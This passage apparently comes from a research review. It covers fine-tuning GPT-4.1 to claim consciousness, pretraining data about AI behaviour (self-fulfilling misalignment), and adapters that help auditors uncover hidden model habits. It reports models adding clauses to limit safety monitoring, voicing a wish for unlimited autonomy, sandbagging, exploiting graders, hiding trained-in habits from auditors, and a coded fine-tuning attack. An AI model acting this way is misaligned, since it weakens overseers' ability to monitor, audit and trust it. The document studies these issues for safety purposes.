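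The new preferences had some effect on the model's actions. When a simulated colleague asked GPT-4.1 to help write a proposal for analysing AI reasoning for safety purposes, the trained model sometimes added clauses to limit this kind of monitoring. The researchers don't count this as misaligned, because the model did it openly and had been invited to contribute. They never saw it sabotage a task, and it stayed helpful even when it said a task conflicted with its preferences. In one of ten prompt settings in a test for broader misalignment, it sometimes said it wanted unlimited autonomy so that it could keep assisting users. But most of the tests recorded what the model said, which is an imperfect guide to what it would do.

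The model may just be playing the part of a conscious AI. When the researchers told the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally moved in the same directions as after fine-tuning, but much further. The 600 fine-tuning examples may therefore work like a weak version of that instruction. A reader of the researchers' forum post argued that the link between claiming consciousness and these preferences is unsurprising, because people widely associate consciousness with moral worth, and wishes for autonomy, privacy and survival follow from that.

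*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) provides evidence against the role-play explanation. When researchers prompted Llama 70B to attend to its own activity, it often claimed to have experiences. Suppressing internal features related to deception and role-play made these claims much more common, and strengthening the features made the claims rarer. If the claims were role-play, the opposite should have happened. But the claims came from a special prompt, not from fine-tuning, and the features covered deception as well as role-play. The result also may not carry over to GPT-4.1.

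Fine-tuning also doesn't seem to reveal a hidden belief in ordinary models that they are sentient. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* tested open-weight models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters with about 50 questions on consciousness, and checked their answers using classifiers trained on their internal activations. The models, which did not include GPT-4.1, consistently denied being sentient.

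It may not matter much to a developer whether the model is playing a role when it expresses the new preferences, as long as it keeps playing it. A model that describes its tendency to take risks has learned something true about its behaviour, whereas GPT-4.1 learned a claim about itself that may well be false and then expressed preferences that people associate with that claim. Other errors in what developers teach a model about itself could also affect the preferences it expresses.

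Training a model to talk about feelings can also affect skills that have little to do with them. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, trained five small open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to express feelings, intentions and self-awareness. Extra training usually lowers a model's scores whatever its content, so they compared each model with a copy trained to sound less human rather than with the original. The more human-sounding models were less prone to flattery when questions invited it and showed less bias when the prompt gave enough information to answer, but they did worse on a test of truthfulness. The effects varied between models, so they are hard to predict for a larger one.

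### Stories about AI in pretraining data

The consciousness experiment changed a finished model, whereas Tice and colleagues studied how text about AI influences a model from the start of training. If most of that text describes AI systems that deceive people or seek power, a model may learn to predict such behaviour from an AI assistant and then produce it when prompted to act as one. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

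They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, which affected about 9 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. For the remaining two, they added synthetic documents amounting to about 1 percent of the data. These documents showed AI systems choosing well in high-stakes situations for one version and choosing badly for the other.

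Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before any assistant training.

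| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the good examples is large, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because 45 and 51 percent are both close to the 50 percent that random choice would give, and the added bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. Removing discussion of AI did lower the rate of misaligned choices, but each version was trained only once, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

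Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same assistant training. When a system message told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the version trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the version trained on bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary version. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. If so, this would limit how self-fulfilling such text is in a finished assistant.

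Developers wouldn't have to repeat an entire pretraining run to use the method. Adding the good examples only in an extra 1 percent of training at the end led to a misalignment rate of 15.2 percent after assistant training, close to the 13.2 percent from adding them throughout. The method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, and it didn't prevent narrow harmful fine-tuning from making a model broadly harmful.

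This is some of the most direct evidence that what a model reads about AI affects how it behaves as an AI. It covers pretraining, whereas the chatbot experiments added descriptions only afterward. However, the models were small and only had to choose between two written options. They also didn't need to work out that the stories applied to them, because the prompt identified them as AI assistants.

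Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, perhaps because a model that has never read about such situations has not learned how an AI should handle them. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering because some text, for example detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, could help a model infer when someone is watching.

### Adapters that make a model report its habits

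If a model has stored information about its habits, an auditor could try to get at it. Models rarely mention a habit when asked a general question, so Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter to make them do so. They started with Llama 3.3 70B and made hundreds of copies, giving each a known habit through a small adapter of its own. One copy, for example, introduces mistakes when a user asks it to fix spelling. They then trained a single further adapter, A, to work with all the copies. For a copy with habit adapter Δᵢ, a general question x and a correct description y of the habit, training lowers the average of

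−log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A),

where M is the original model. Only A changes. The same questions go to every copy, so the adapter can't succeed by learning one answer. It has to make the answer depend on what Δᵢ has done to the model. A second round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over plausible inventions.

The main test used 56 models with hidden habits, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests. Their creators had also trained them not to admit to these habits. An AI investigator found the habit 59 percent of the time with the introspection adapter and 53 percent of the time with the next best tool. The improvement is modest. The investigator could also make ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as a success, so a real auditor would have had to check up to nine wrong guesses too.

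The adapter also helped to detect an attack on fine-tuning services in which a customer trains a model to answer harmful requests written in a secret code. The training file can look harmless because its contents are either innocent or encrypted. With the adapter attached and another program summarising the answers, the researchers identified the model's willingness to comply in 57.8 percent of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models they tested. The answers never mentioned the code itself. Attaching an adapter requires access to the weights, so the company that provides the service could run this check on a closed model, but a customer couldn't.

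On the Llama model with 52 known ways of exploiting an automatic grader, the adapter raised the number of disclosed habits from 2 to 16. Even with the adapter, the model never said that it was trying to score well with the grader, which was the aim behind all 52 habits. The researchers had trained the adapter to report one habit per model, which may not prepare it to describe a goal that connects many habits.

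### How far an auditor can trust the answer

The adapter makes many false reports. When a model lacks the habits used in training, the adapter tends to attribute some of them to it anyway, especially when the researchers attach it to the original model with no added habit. In another test, the researchers counted claims of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Such claims appeared in 33 percent of answers from two models that did sandbag, and in 15.8 percent of answers from similar models that didn't. Suppose that one model in ten sandbags. If an auditor asks one question and gets such a claim, the chance that it is true is

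(0.1 · 0.33) / (0.1 · 0.33 + 0.9 · 0.158) ≈ 0.19.

More questions would help the auditor only to the extent that the model's errors vary from one answer to the next.

The adapter also works less well on habits that a model had before the adapter's training began. For two such habits, its descriptions were correct 8 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 22 to 26 percent when the researchers added the same habits later. A developer looking for habits from pretraining would have the same difficulty.

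The adapter worked better in larger models. The share of correct descriptions of new habits similar to those in its training rose from 37.7 percent in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 percent in one with 14 billion. Even a single added vector more than doubled the rate in the larger model. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information was already in the model and that the adapter mostly brings it out. They don't claim this is introspection in the sense of *Looking Inward*.

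The same knowledge that lets a model report a habit could also help it hide that habit. The adapter got past the training that had taught the 56 models not to confess, but that training covered particular habits. A model that understood the audit and had its own reasons to hide something might be harder to expose. Other research has found deceptive behaviour in language models, so auditors can't assume that every model will cooperate. A model can also mislead auditors without a motive to deceive them, as the smaller GPT-4.1 models did when they called themselves mostly harmless after retraining but still gave harmful replies.

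These risks matter less when a model reports a problem than when it reports none. If a model reports that it adds mistakes when fixing spelling, an auditor can give it a hundred misspelled texts and count the mistakes it adds. If it reports nothing unusual, the auditor has no specific behaviour to test and still needs to look for problems in other ways.
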